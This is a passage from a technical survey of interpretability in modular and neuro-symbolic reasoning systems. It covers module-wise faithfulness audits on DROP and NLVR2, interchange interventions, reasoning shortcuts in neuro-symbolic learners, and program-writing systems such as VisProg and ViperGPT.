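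| Example layouts, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Example layouts and labels for module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The *extract-answer* module reads the passage and predicts the answer directly. It helps with questions that the other modules can't express, but it produces no steps to inspect. Whenever the parser chooses it, the more readable modules are also not trained on that question. Removing it improved the score for the steps from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score by 2.7 points.

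A network can also lack a module it needs. To find the longest touchdown, *find* should select every touchdown and *find-max-num* should pick the largest number. Without *find-max-num*, *find* has to select the longest touchdown by itself, which isn't what its name describes. Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules and report that the steps "deteriorated" to a score of 8.4, where lower is better. That is worse than the 6.5 of the version with labels for module outputs, but better than the 11.2 of the version without them. The argument for small, single-purpose modules is plausible, but this result supports it only if the reduced network also had the output labels.

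The labels for module outputs were rough and generated automatically, using a method from *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019). For a question about the longest touchdown, a program looks up every mention of "touchdown" in the passage and assumes that the nearest number belongs in the output of *find-num*. Such labels covered about 5% of the training questions and only two modules, *find-num* and *find-date*. They still improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) without reducing accuracy. Modules that had no labels also improved, with *find* going from 13.7 to 7.6 and *filter* from 16.9 to 10.7. A wrong output from *find* makes it hard for *find-num* to match its label, so training *find-num* on labels also helps correct *find*.

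### Consistency instead of labels

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found a way to improve the steps on DROP without labelling any of them. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both begin with *find[field goal]*, so the module should give the same output for both. The researchers added a penalty for any difference between the two outputs:

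KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the module's attention over the passage for the two questions, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty doesn't require the correct output, or even the answer to the second question, so the team could make up partner questions, such as "What were the field goals?", from templates.

The answer score on the test set rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of MTMSN, a comparable network without modules. The score for the steps, where lower is better, fell from 46.3 to 13.0 on the annotations from the 2020 audit. These totals aren't comparable with the 11.2 and 6.5 above. The 46.3 is higher than the score of any single module, so the two papers must combine the module scores differently. *Find* improved from 14.3 to 4.4, but *project*, which already did well, worsened from 0.9 to 1.4.

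Consistent outputs can still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues showed this by training on only three kinds of question and varying which of them had partners:

| Questions with partners | Answer F1 on counting questions | Score of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| longest and shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| longest, shortest and counting | 58.8 | 25.9 |

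Without partners, *find* directly selected the longest or shortest field goal, even though the layout had a separate module for that choice. The penalty works when enough different questions depend on the same step. When only the "longest" and counting questions had partners, the network could satisfy the penalty by selecting the longest field goal for both the original question and its made-up partner. Adding "shortest" questions prevents this, because the longest field goal usually isn't also the shortest.

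Later work has not always measured the accuracy of intermediate outputs. In *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023) trained a module network on correct intermediate outputs for questions about photographs. Each module often received the correct output of the previous step at first, then had to rely more on the previous module's actual output as training went on. This should help for the same reasons as the labels in the 2020 audit, but the researchers scored only the final answers and judged the intermediate outputs by looking at example pictures.

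### Do better steps generalize better?

If modules perform the functions they are named for, they should also work in new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways: training on short layouts and testing on long ones, training on layouts with at most one *filter* and testing on layouts with two or more, and training on layouts that never combined *filter* and *with-relation* and testing on layouts that did. Networks with better intermediate steps did not generalize better, and the network with the flexible counter, which had the worst steps, tended to generalize best.

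On DROP they found the opposite. They trained the text network on questions with a maximum or "greater than" and tested it on questions with a minimum or "less than", supplying the gold programs in both training and testing. Labels for module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. This makes sense, because a *find* module that has learned to select the longest touchdown is useless when the question is about the shortest. Gupta and colleagues also saw gains on kinds of layout absent from training. Their penalty raised the score from 29.5 to 47.2 on complex arithmetic, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that filter a set before taking its maximum or minimum.

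The difference may arise because the flexible counter hardly depends on its modules. It can rely on what LXMERT has learned instead, so new layouts give it little trouble. The text network has to pass results from step to step, so a step that computes the wrong thing causes errors when another step uses its output. Neither paper tests this explanation. Either way, good generalization is not a reliable sign that the steps are right, since the network with the worst steps on NLVR2 also generalized well.

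### Correct steps and steps that matter

Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept the audit as a test of faithfulness. Besides objecting to human labels, they argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless cite Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness on a scale, and offer module-wise faithfulness as an example of such grading.

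Both papers have a point, because the audit measures something useful under a misleading name. F1 measures whether a step is correct, not whether it affects the answer. An incorrect step can still determine the answer, as in the version with the plain sum. Once *filter* has given its output, the rest of "All the dogs are black" is fixed arithmetic, so that output has to affect the answer. Yet the steps had an F1 of only 0.28. *Find* received LXMERT's encoding of the whole sentence and picture, so it could have learned to select any boxes that led to the right total, whether or not they contained dogs.

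The audit provides some indirect evidence about causes. If the flexible counter had relied on the selected boxes as the names imply, its accuracy should have collapsed, because the boxes mostly missed their objects. Its accuracy was only half a point below LXMERT's, so much of the information behind its answers must have come some other way. An F1 of 0.89, on the other hand, would not prove that the answers depended on the boxes.

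An experimenter could test whether the answer depends on a step's output by overwriting that output. If someone changes both *find[dogs]* steps to output only the black dog, the answer to "All the dogs are black" should switch from false to true. The 2020 audit contains no such test, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed a systematic version, the interchange intervention, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They run a network on two inputs, copy one internal value from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as it would in the intended program.

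Their smallest example is a network that computes AND correctly for all four possible inputs. It has two internal values, meant to stand for the two inputs x₁ and x₂ (1 for true and 0 for false):

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 for two true inputs and at most 0.55 for any others. Running the network on (false, true) gives h₂ = 0.5. If we then replace h₁ with its value from (true, false), which is 0.45, both internal values stand for "true", so AND should return true. But the sum is 0.95, so the output is false. This happens because each value also depends slightly on the other input, and the sum doesn't reach the threshold without that contribution. Over all possible swaps, the network gives the correct AND output in only 81.25% of cases. One could run the same test on the AND modules of LINN or MANAS.

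Geiger and colleagues also found that correct intermediate values don't guarantee the right causal structure. In one task, a picture contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The researchers trained an ordinary image network in three ways and tested it on digits in positions where they had not appeared in training:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct after a swap |
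|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Plus labels for the four digits | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Plus training on swaps | 93.93% | 94.85% |

The experiment used the labels to train small classifiers to read each digit from the network's internal values. This made the digits easier to read, but didn't make the network use them as intended. Labels affect a module network's computation more directly, because the next module receives the labelled output. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that the 2020 audit's remedy fixes the link between trace and answer when it makes modules do what their names say.

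### Audits from 2026

Researchers have since applied tests of this kind to language models that write out their intermediate steps. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a written structure fully determines the answer. In one, the model fills in a true-or-false checklist for a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the weighted sum of the items. The researchers then edited the checklist and asked the model for the grade again.

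The study tested 12 models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. On three of the four tasks, requiring the answer to follow the edit as well as agree with the structure lowered the average share of passing cases by 18 to 23 percentage points. The largest drop was on a task where the model traces the values of variables through a short computer program. Qwen3-235B's answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but also followed the edit in only 16% of cases. The model could work out the answer from the program itself, so it didn't need its trace. Much of the problem disappeared when an external tool calculated the answer from the structure, which is the same remedy as replacing a flexible counter with a sum.

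Other researchers have removed modules to see what fails. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) trained four parts of a language model to specialize in functions such as language, logic and social reasoning. They report that removing a part causes large drops on the benchmarks that need it. They also found that tests borrowed from neuroscience identified the language and logic parts but not the social one, perhaps because the test set was too small. Such specialization may be rare in models that weren't trained for it. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found that only one of six groups of experts in a large model held up as a separate module.

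Names can also mislead when the modules are ordinary software. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind MANAS, examined an agent system with 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science. They checked what each module computes and whether the result reaches any output. For 18 modules, the result never reaches an output, and none of the other seven influences what the system does next. The "holographic memory" fills its codes with random numbers, and the "theory of mind" module returns 0.7 multiplied by a power of 0.9. Language-model agents first reviewed the code. The researchers didn't measure how reliable those agents were, but they followed up with experiments on 11 of the modules. They also repaired two modules. The planner's success rate rose from 2.8% to 100%, so its name described something the software could do once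 connected properly.

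## Exact logic over learned concepts, and how it can be right with wrong concepts

In the networks that Subramanian and colleagues audited, training on answers allowed the *find* module to do the *filter* module's work. This can't happen if both modules are ordinary program code. Some researchers have therefore written the reasoning modules by hand and trained only the parts that recognize objects and turn questions into programs.

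### NS-VQA: Python functions and a table of objects

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with three parts. A scene parser finds the objects in a picture and records the shape, size, color, material and position of each in a table. A question parser, a recurrent network, turns the question into a program. An executor made of short Python functions then runs the program on the table. In the red cube example, the program for "Is there a red cube?" is *scene*, *filter_shape[cube]*, *filter_color[red]*, *exist*. *Scene* lists all three objects, and each filter passes on a shorter list.

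NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. It needed 4,000 training pictures with labels for every object, and 270 correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates. After learning from these programs, the question parser improved by trial and error, with correct answers as the reward. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90.

Yi and colleagues also checked the programs themselves. An earlier system by Johnson and colleagues recovered only about half of the correct programs after training on 9,000 of them, and it tended to reach correct answers through long, wrong programs. After training on the same number of programs, NS-VQA produced programs that were almost all correct.

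### Learning concepts from answers

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, removed the labels for object attributes and the example programs. In their system, NS-CL, each concept is a learned vector. A network called ShapeOf turns the image of an object o into another vector, and the closeness of the two gives the probability that the object is, say, a cube:

P(cube) = sigmoid((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

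Here γ and τ are constants that shift and scale the result. The executor's functions are fixed, as in NS-VQA, but they pass on a probability for each object instead of a definite list. A *filter* step might return 0.97, 0.95 and 0.02 for the three objects in the example. Ordinary gradient training can therefore use errors in the final answer to adjust the concept vectors.

NS-CL reached 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 pictures, less than a tenth of the full set. But its object detector had learned from 4,000 pictures with labelled boxes, people had written the list of operations, and training had to start with simple questions about single objects. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) presents the framework again and says it needs no annotations on images, but this omits the labelled boxes used to train the detector.

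NS-CL also learned the right concepts, classifying object properties with about 99% accuracy, and it recovered more than 99.9% of the programs. One likely reason is that many CLEVR answers name a concept directly. For example, the answer "cube" to the question "What is the shape of the red object?" is almost a concept label. No CLEVR question asks directly for a spatial relation, which Mao and colleagues give as the reason NS-CL learned relations less accurately.

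### What the code guarantees

Exact modules settle part of what the 2020 audit had to measure. *Count* counts and *filter* filters, on every input. In NS-VQA, the answer also depends only on the program and the table, so there is no way around the steps. If someone changes the red cube's entry to "blue", the answer to "Is there a red cube?" becomes no. (The one exception is a program whose steps don't fit together, in which case NS-VQA picks an answer at random.)

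The code doesn't guarantee that the program matches the question or that the table matches the picture. Yi and colleagues found a clear case in which the table was wrong. They trained NS-VQA on pictures in which cubes were always gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders always red, green, purple or cyan, then tested it on pictures with the colors reversed. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below all four other systems in the comparison. The scene parser had learned to identify shapes by their color, so it could enter a red cube in the table as a cylinder, and the executor would then apply correct logic to the wrong shape. When the shape classifier received only grayscale images, accuracy on the reversed pictures was 98.4%.

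The shape labels in that experiment were correct, but the network still learned the wrong thing from them. When training includes only final answers, there is even less to ensure that a concept matches its name.

### The smallest reasoning shortcut

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied systems that learn concepts from raw input and derive the answer from them with given logical rules. They define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but has the wrong meaning. Most of their tasks use the same rule for every input, so the system effectively has a single layout.

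Suppose the input is two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the two bits: 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One network reads each image separately, and exact code computes the XOR. The network can treat the two digits in four ways:

| How the network reads the images | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
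| both as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both as 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows both give the correct label every time, because flipping both bits never changes whether they match. More training data can't rule out either one, since the table already covers every possible input. Which of the two the network learns may depend only on its random starting values.

Suppose it learns the flip and receives images of 1 and 0. The trace then lists the first bit as 0, the second as 1, and their XOR as 1. Both bits are wrong, but the answer is right. The trace is still readable, the XOR module computes XOR, and changing either bit in the trace changes the answer as expected. A person who sees the two bits can also predict the answer.

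The number of shortcuts grows quickly if one network reads both images together, because it can then treat each pair differently. There are 256 ways to map the four pairs to four pairs, and 16 of them fit every label, so 15 are shortcuts. In general, Marconato and colleagues count the maps α from true concepts g to learned concepts that satisfy

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

where β is the rule that turns concepts into labels. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, an unrestricted network can map them to one another in M^M ways. For the XOR of three bits, M is 4 for each of the two labels, which gives 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 maps that fit.

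In their three-bit experiment, the networks received the true bits as input, which made perception as easy as possible. They tried three well-known ways of combining networks with logic and kept 30 highly accurate models of each. All 90 models had learned a shortcut. When they made the networks process each bit separately, none of the models learned one. The odd number of bits probably helped prevent shortcuts, because flipping all three bits always changes the label. With two bits, flipping both would have left the label unchanged, so a model could have learned flipped bits and still predicted the labels correctly.

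### Right sums, wrong digits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with handwritten digits. The training data are one picture of a 4 and a 5, labelled 9, and one of a 3 and a 2, labelled 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right.

DeepProbLog, one of the three systems in the 2023 experiments, shows why training doesn't correct such a reading. It computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that produce it:

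P(sum = 9) = P(0, 9) + P(1, 8) + … + P(9, 0)

A network that is certain of (3, 6) makes this probability 1, just as one that is certain of (4, 5) does.

The 2023 team measured the effect on a larger task, MNIST-EvenOdd. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The pairs allow a network to swap even digits for odd ones and keep every sum correct. For example, 4 and 8 have the same sum as 5 and 7. The scores below are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs:

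| System | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog with an entropy term | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |

The entropy term encourages a network to use all ten digits about equally often. It made the sums much more accurate but left the digits just as wrong. Guessing the digits at random would score about 10%, so the networks must have learned to misread them consistently. Semantic Loss shows the largest gap, but a separate neural layer predicts its sums and could bypass the digits. DeepProbLog is a better example of exact logic because its sums come only from its digits.

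The problem also appears outside toy tasks. On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of these labels were poor, so the concept score partly reflects the quality of the labels.

### When a task allows shortcuts

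A shortcut needs two things: a rule that gives the same answer for different concepts, and a network flexible enough to confuse those concepts. Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts a task has:

- **The rule.** If the label is 2c₁ + c₂, each pair of bits has its own label and there are no shortcuts. If it is c₁ OR c₂, three pairs share a label.
- **The training data.** With all 100 pairs of digits, only a pair of zeros adds up to 0, and the other digits follow from there, provided that one network reads each digit separately.
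- **The training objective.** An extra penalty can exclude some wrong readings.
- **The network's architecture.** Separate processing prevents the network from mixing up two objects.

The rule and the data are usually known before training, so researchers can look for shortcuts in advance. The countrss program, part of the rsbench benchmark collection, estimates how many shortcuts a task has. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura and colleagues present a method that checks whether a task has any. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast on every large task is unlikely to exist. They also show that ruling out swaps of two concepts isn't enough, because a task without such swaps can still allow three or more concepts to trade places in a cycle.

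### How well the remedies work

The 2023 team tested three additions to training on MNIST-EvenOdd. Reconstruction makes a second network redraw the image from the concepts, and the other two are the entropy term and labels for the digits. These are the F1 scores for the digits:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
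| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single added technique solved the problem for any system. Reconstruction can stop a network from giving two digits the same name, because the network couldn't then redraw both. But it doesn't stop the network from swapping their names, since a network that reads every 0 as 1 can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1. Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

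Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and they exclude every shortcut if they cover all combinations of concepts. Covering them all is usually too expensive, and a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations but still misread the others. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), try to reduce the cost by giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept and having it classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling, but only if the network places examples of the same concept close together and apart from examples of other concepts. This is harder to achieve for concepts that don't have a distinctive look.

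Training on several tasks at once worked best in the 2023 experiments. On three pairs of digits, the digit score was 0.0 for all three systems when they learned only sums, and ranged from 37.6 to 78.1 when they learned only products. When they learned both, it ranged from 98.3 to 99.8.

However, the choice of tasks matters. In the small example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, adding the product as a second label rules out reading 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, because 3 · 6 is 18, not 20. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, so the 2025 overview is wrong to state that only the correct reading remains. A third label, for whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out the swap.

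This favors input-adaptive architectures. A system that uses the same concepts in many layouts is in effect training on many tasks, and a wrong concept would have to give correct answers in all of them to go uncorrected. The variety of CLEVR's questions may be another reason NS-CL learned the right concepts, and Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they paired questions that shared a *find* step.

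If shortcuts remain, a model can at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. For the images 1 and 0 in the XOR task, it should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 50% each. Many systems can't express this because they predict each concept independently. If each bit has a 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of 25%, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the label is wrong half the time. Training therefore pushes such a system to assign high probability to one reading, which may be the wrong one.

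A method called bears avoids this by training 5 to 10 concept networks that all fit the labels but whose concept predictions differ as much as possible, then averaging them. On driving scenes, the predictions might differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights. NeSyDM (2026) uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. The overview reports that its uncertainty is at least as reliable as that of bears. Both methods show people which concepts to distrust and which to label first, but neither removes the shortcuts.

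### Do pretrained vision models help?

Pretraining makes it easier to tell objects apart, but a network can tell 0 from 1 perfectly and still swap their names. In the experiment on three bits, even perfect perception didn't prevent shortcuts. NS-CL did learn the right concepts, but its concept accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points without pretraining on ImageNet.

A pretrained model that already connects images with words could help more, because it can supply the missing concept labels. According to the 2025 overview, these labels can be very noisy, since large pretrained models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. The overview also mentions theoretical limits on concept errors when the concept network is pretrained. Pretraining is therefore likely to help to the extent that it attaches the right names to concepts, which better vision alone won't do.

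### What an exact layout can explain

If the learned concepts match their names, exact logic ensures that the answer follows for the reasons stated in the trace. Anyone claiming that a layout explains a model still has to establish that the concepts match their names, and neither correct answers nor successful interventions on the trace can establish this.

The concepts' names matter as soon as somebody relies on them. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops when it should, but its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be that there was a red light. If an engineer reuses its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

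*Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) proposes checkpoints between the parts of an AI system, where software checks the type and range of each value and records the decision. This would make the trace easier to inspect, but a false "red light: yes" has the same type and range as a true one, so these checks would not catch it. Checking the concept's meaning requires labelled examples or a proof that the task has no shortcuts.

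A few labelled examples may also be enough to correct the names. In the XOR task, a single labelled image shows whether the network has learned the flip, and if it has, we can rename its outputs. But if a network gives pedestrians and red lights the same value, renaming can't tell them apart.

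## Programs written by language models and run step by step

NS-VQA needed 270 labelled programs to learn how to parse questions about one kind of computer-generated picture. Large language models made this training unnecessary, because a model trained on a lot of code can write a program for a new question after seeing a few examples. The language model is the controller, and its program is the layout. The modules are vision models that other teams have already trained for jobs such as finding objects.

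### A VisProg program, line by line

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, introduced VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes programs from a set of 20 modules. Its prompt contains some instructions with hand-written programs, followed by the new instruction. For "Replace the BMW with an Audi and cloudy sky with clear sky", GPT-3 wrote seven lines:

| Line | Program | What happens |
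|---|---|---|
| 1 | OBJ0 = Seg(image=IMAGE) | a segmentation model divides the picture into regions |
| 2 | OBJ1 = Select(image=IMAGE, object=OBJ0, query='BMW') | an image-text model picks the region that best matches "BMW" |
| 3 | IMAGE0 = Replace(image=IMAGE, object=OBJ1, prompt='Audi') | an image generator paints an Audi over that region |
| 4 | OBJ1 = Seg(image=IMAGE0) | the segmentation model divides the edited picture |
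| 5 | OBJ2 = Select(image=IMAGE0, object=OBJ1, query='cloudy sky') | the image-text model picks the sky |
| 6 | IMAGE1 = Replace(image=IMAGE0, object=OBJ2, prompt='clear sky') | the image generator paints a clear sky |
| 7 | RESULT = IMAGE1 | the second edited picture becomes the output |

An interpreter runs the lines in order and stores each result under the name on the left. Each module also produces a piece of a web page that shows its inputs and output. The interpreter joins these pieces into a trace that Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. If the Audi appears where a van used to be, a reader can see from line 2 that Select picked the van.

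Even parts of this program are easy to misread. In line 2, OBJ1 is the BMW, but from line 4 on it is all the regions in the edited picture. Select returns the best match however bad it is, so it would pick something even in a picture with no BMW. GPT-3 can't prevent this because it writes the program without access to the picture.

### Did the rationales help people?

Gupta and Kembhavi tested whether people could get better results by reading the rationales and rewording their instructions. One task was to label people and objects using outside knowledge, with 100 instructions such as "Tag the CEO of IBM". The F1 score for finding and naming the right things rose from 63.7 to 75.7. In the image editing task, the share of correct results rose from 59.8% to 66.4%, or seven more successes out of 107 instructions.

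This is closer to real use than asking people whether an explanation looks clear. But the paper doesn't report how many people took part, and the study had no control group that reworded instructions after seeing only the final picture. Someone who saw the wrong face labelled might well have changed "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM" without a rationale. Another revision added "table-merged", a category name used by the segmentation model, which would have been hard to guess from the output alone. So the rationales probably helped, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

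Gupta and Kembhavi also used the rationales to diagnose errors. They inspected about 100 per task and found that wrong programs were the leading source of error on GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, affecting 16% of the samples. For the task of judging statements about pairs of photographs, they estimated that a better question-answering module could raise accuracy by up to 24%.

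### ViperGPT and faithfulness by construction

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaced VisProg's restricted language with ordinary Python. They gave Codex, a language model trained on code, a description of the available functions and had it write a new function for each query. For a picture with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program does three things:

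1. It calls find("muffin"), which returns eight image patches.
2. It calls find("kid"), which returns two.
3. It divides the first count by the second, rounds down, and returns 4.

If the detector had missed a muffin, the program would have computed 7 // 2 and returned 3, and the trace would have shown the seven patches. Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". For the layout this is right. The Python interpreter runs exactly what is written, whereas Stack-NMN's diagrams show a rounded version of a computation that mixes nine modules. Changing a variable in the ViperGPT program also has exactly the effect on the answer that the code implies. (The programs printed in the paper lack their original comments and error handling, but Surís and colleagues state that the logic is unchanged.)

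The guarantee doesn't cover whether find("muffin") finds muffins. ViperGPT's detector was trained on a separate task, so its training didn't push it to take over another module's job, as happened with the *find* modules in the 2020 audit. That makes its name more trustworthy, but Surís and colleagues didn't check the intermediate outputs, which they considered impractical without labels. Instead, they disabled one module at a time, for example by making find return the whole picture, and measured how much worse the programs got at locating described objects. The vision modules and Python operations were about equally important. This shows that the steps affect the result, which is more than most of the studies of modular networks established, but a module can affect the result without performing the function it is named for.

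### What the program leaves unexplained

Each call to a vision model is a single line in the program, and the trace doesn't show how the model arrived at its output. This matters little for a step like finding muffins, because anyone can check the result by looking at the patches. It matters more for ViperGPT's simple_query function, which passes a question to BLIP-2, a model that can answer questions about pictures by itself.

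The trace doesn't explain why the language model wrote this program instead of another, either. Codex took "fair" to mean an equal split by number, but it could have written a program that compared the sizes of the muffins. A reader can only judge whether the choice was sensible. The examples in the prompt also influence the program. VisProg got its best score on GQA, 50.5%, by running five programs written from different sets of examples and taking the most common answer. (Its question-answering module alone scored 47.8%.) No single program fully explains an answer chosen from five, which is similar to the problem with MANAS's 20 layouts.

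A program's trace can also be faithful but explain nothing, for example when the program's only line passes the whole question to BLIP-2. This is the same kind of bypass as the *extract-answer* module in the 2020 audit, and some systems encourage it. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instructs the language model to write programs that put the full question to the question-answering model if they find no answer. If a program crashes or fails a test, the system discards its result and uses a single vision model instead.

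PropTest has a language model write tests before it writes the program. For "What kind of cuisine is this?", the tests require the answer to be a string of one or two words, and another call to a language model has to confirm that it names a cuisine. With Llama3-8B writing the code, PropTest raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points to 46.1%. But the share of questions on which the program failed and the single model answered instead also rose, from 3.3% to 10.0%. On RefCOCO+, where the task is to locate a described object, that share rose from 7.6% to 19.8%, so the program didn't produce the answer for about one in five descriptions.

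Koo and colleagues checked whether falling back on a single model explains PropTest's improvement, and found that it mostly doesn't. Without the fallback, PropTest still beat ViperGPT on GQA by 43.8% to 39.1%, though the two tied at 42.8% on a benchmark that requires outside knowledge. Running the tests added only 0.3 points on GQA. Most of the benefit came from including the tests in the prompt when the language model wrote the program. The tests wouldn't catch much faulty reasoning, since either answer passes a test that checks for "yes" or "no".

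### Wrong programs and right answers

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, examined 100 ViperGPT-style programs from each of three datasets and sorted the failures by cause. Errors in the program's logic accounted for 58% of failures overall and for 49% to 62% on the individual datasets. Most of the rest came from the vision models. The program is therefore the most common source of failure, but it is also the most readable part of the system. This is encouraging for transparency, since anyone who can read Python can look for a logic error.

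The debugger consists of two language models, a critic and a refiner. The critic reads the program and a record of every line executed and every variable that changed, then marks the part that seems wrong. The refiner rewrites that part. In one example, the question is whether some skiers wear jackets of the same color. The list of colors contains two different values, but the program returns "yes", so the critic flags the last line.

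The debugger improved accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points. Not all of this came from the execution record, as Wu and colleagues showed by training a version without it. Averaged over six datasets, debugging added 1.2 points without the record and 2.2 points with it. The record was more useful for detecting errors than for fixing them:

| Average over six datasets | Without the execution record | With it |
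|---|---|---|
| Critic correctly judges whether a program is right | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| Refiner repairs a wrong program | 30.7% | 31.8% |

This resembles the forward-prediction test that Hu and colleagues ran on Stack-NMN, except that the judge is a trained model instead of a person. The judge got better at telling good programs from bad ones when it read the intermediate values. This result doesn't show whether people would benefit as much.

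A wrong program can also give the right answer. Wu and colleagues ran into this when they collected training data, because they had counted a program as correct whenever its output matched the label. They then read 100 of these programs from each dataset:

| Dataset | Kind of answer | Wrong programs among those with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | a number | 13% |
| GQA | a word or phrase | 16% |
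| RefCOCO | a box in the picture | 19% |
| NLVR2 | true or false | 40% |

One would expect this pattern from the work on reasoning shortcuts, because wrong reasoning can more easily reach the right answer when there are fewer possible answers.

*Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this problem and reports in its abstract that 33% of the correct answers came from incorrect programs. The published version, *ViUniT* (2025), repeats the figure. The introduction of the 2024 version instead gives 33% as the share of programs that were correct. That must be a slip, because the introduction also reports that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of all programs, needed significant rewriting, which is possible only if 33% were incorrect.

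Even so, the figure is rough. In the paper's main human evaluation, two experienced programmers graded 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. They rated 77% fully correct and 14% incorrect, and the rest had smaller problems. The graders didn't agree closely. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 on the full scale and 0.59 when programs were simply split into right and wrong. Depending on how strictly the programs are judged, roughly a seventh to a third of the right answers on GQA came from faulty programs.

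ViUniT tries to catch these programs by running them on new pictures. For each question, a language model writes descriptions of possible scenes along with the right answers, and an image generator draws the scenes. The system then keeps whichever of five candidate programs gets the most test pictures right. Among programs that gave the correct answer, the share that were fully correct rose from 77% to 86%. People judged only 75% of the tests to be correct. In the incorrect ones, the generated picture often lacked an object it was supposed to contain.

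The more readable option isn't always more accurate, though. When CodeLlama-7B wrote the programs, picking the best of five gave 49.3% accuracy on GQA. Writing a single program and passing the question to BLIP-2 whenever that program did badly on the tests gave 54.2%. Panagopoulou and colleagues describe a model like BLIP-2 as "more reliable but less interpretable".

### Running code versus writing out reasons

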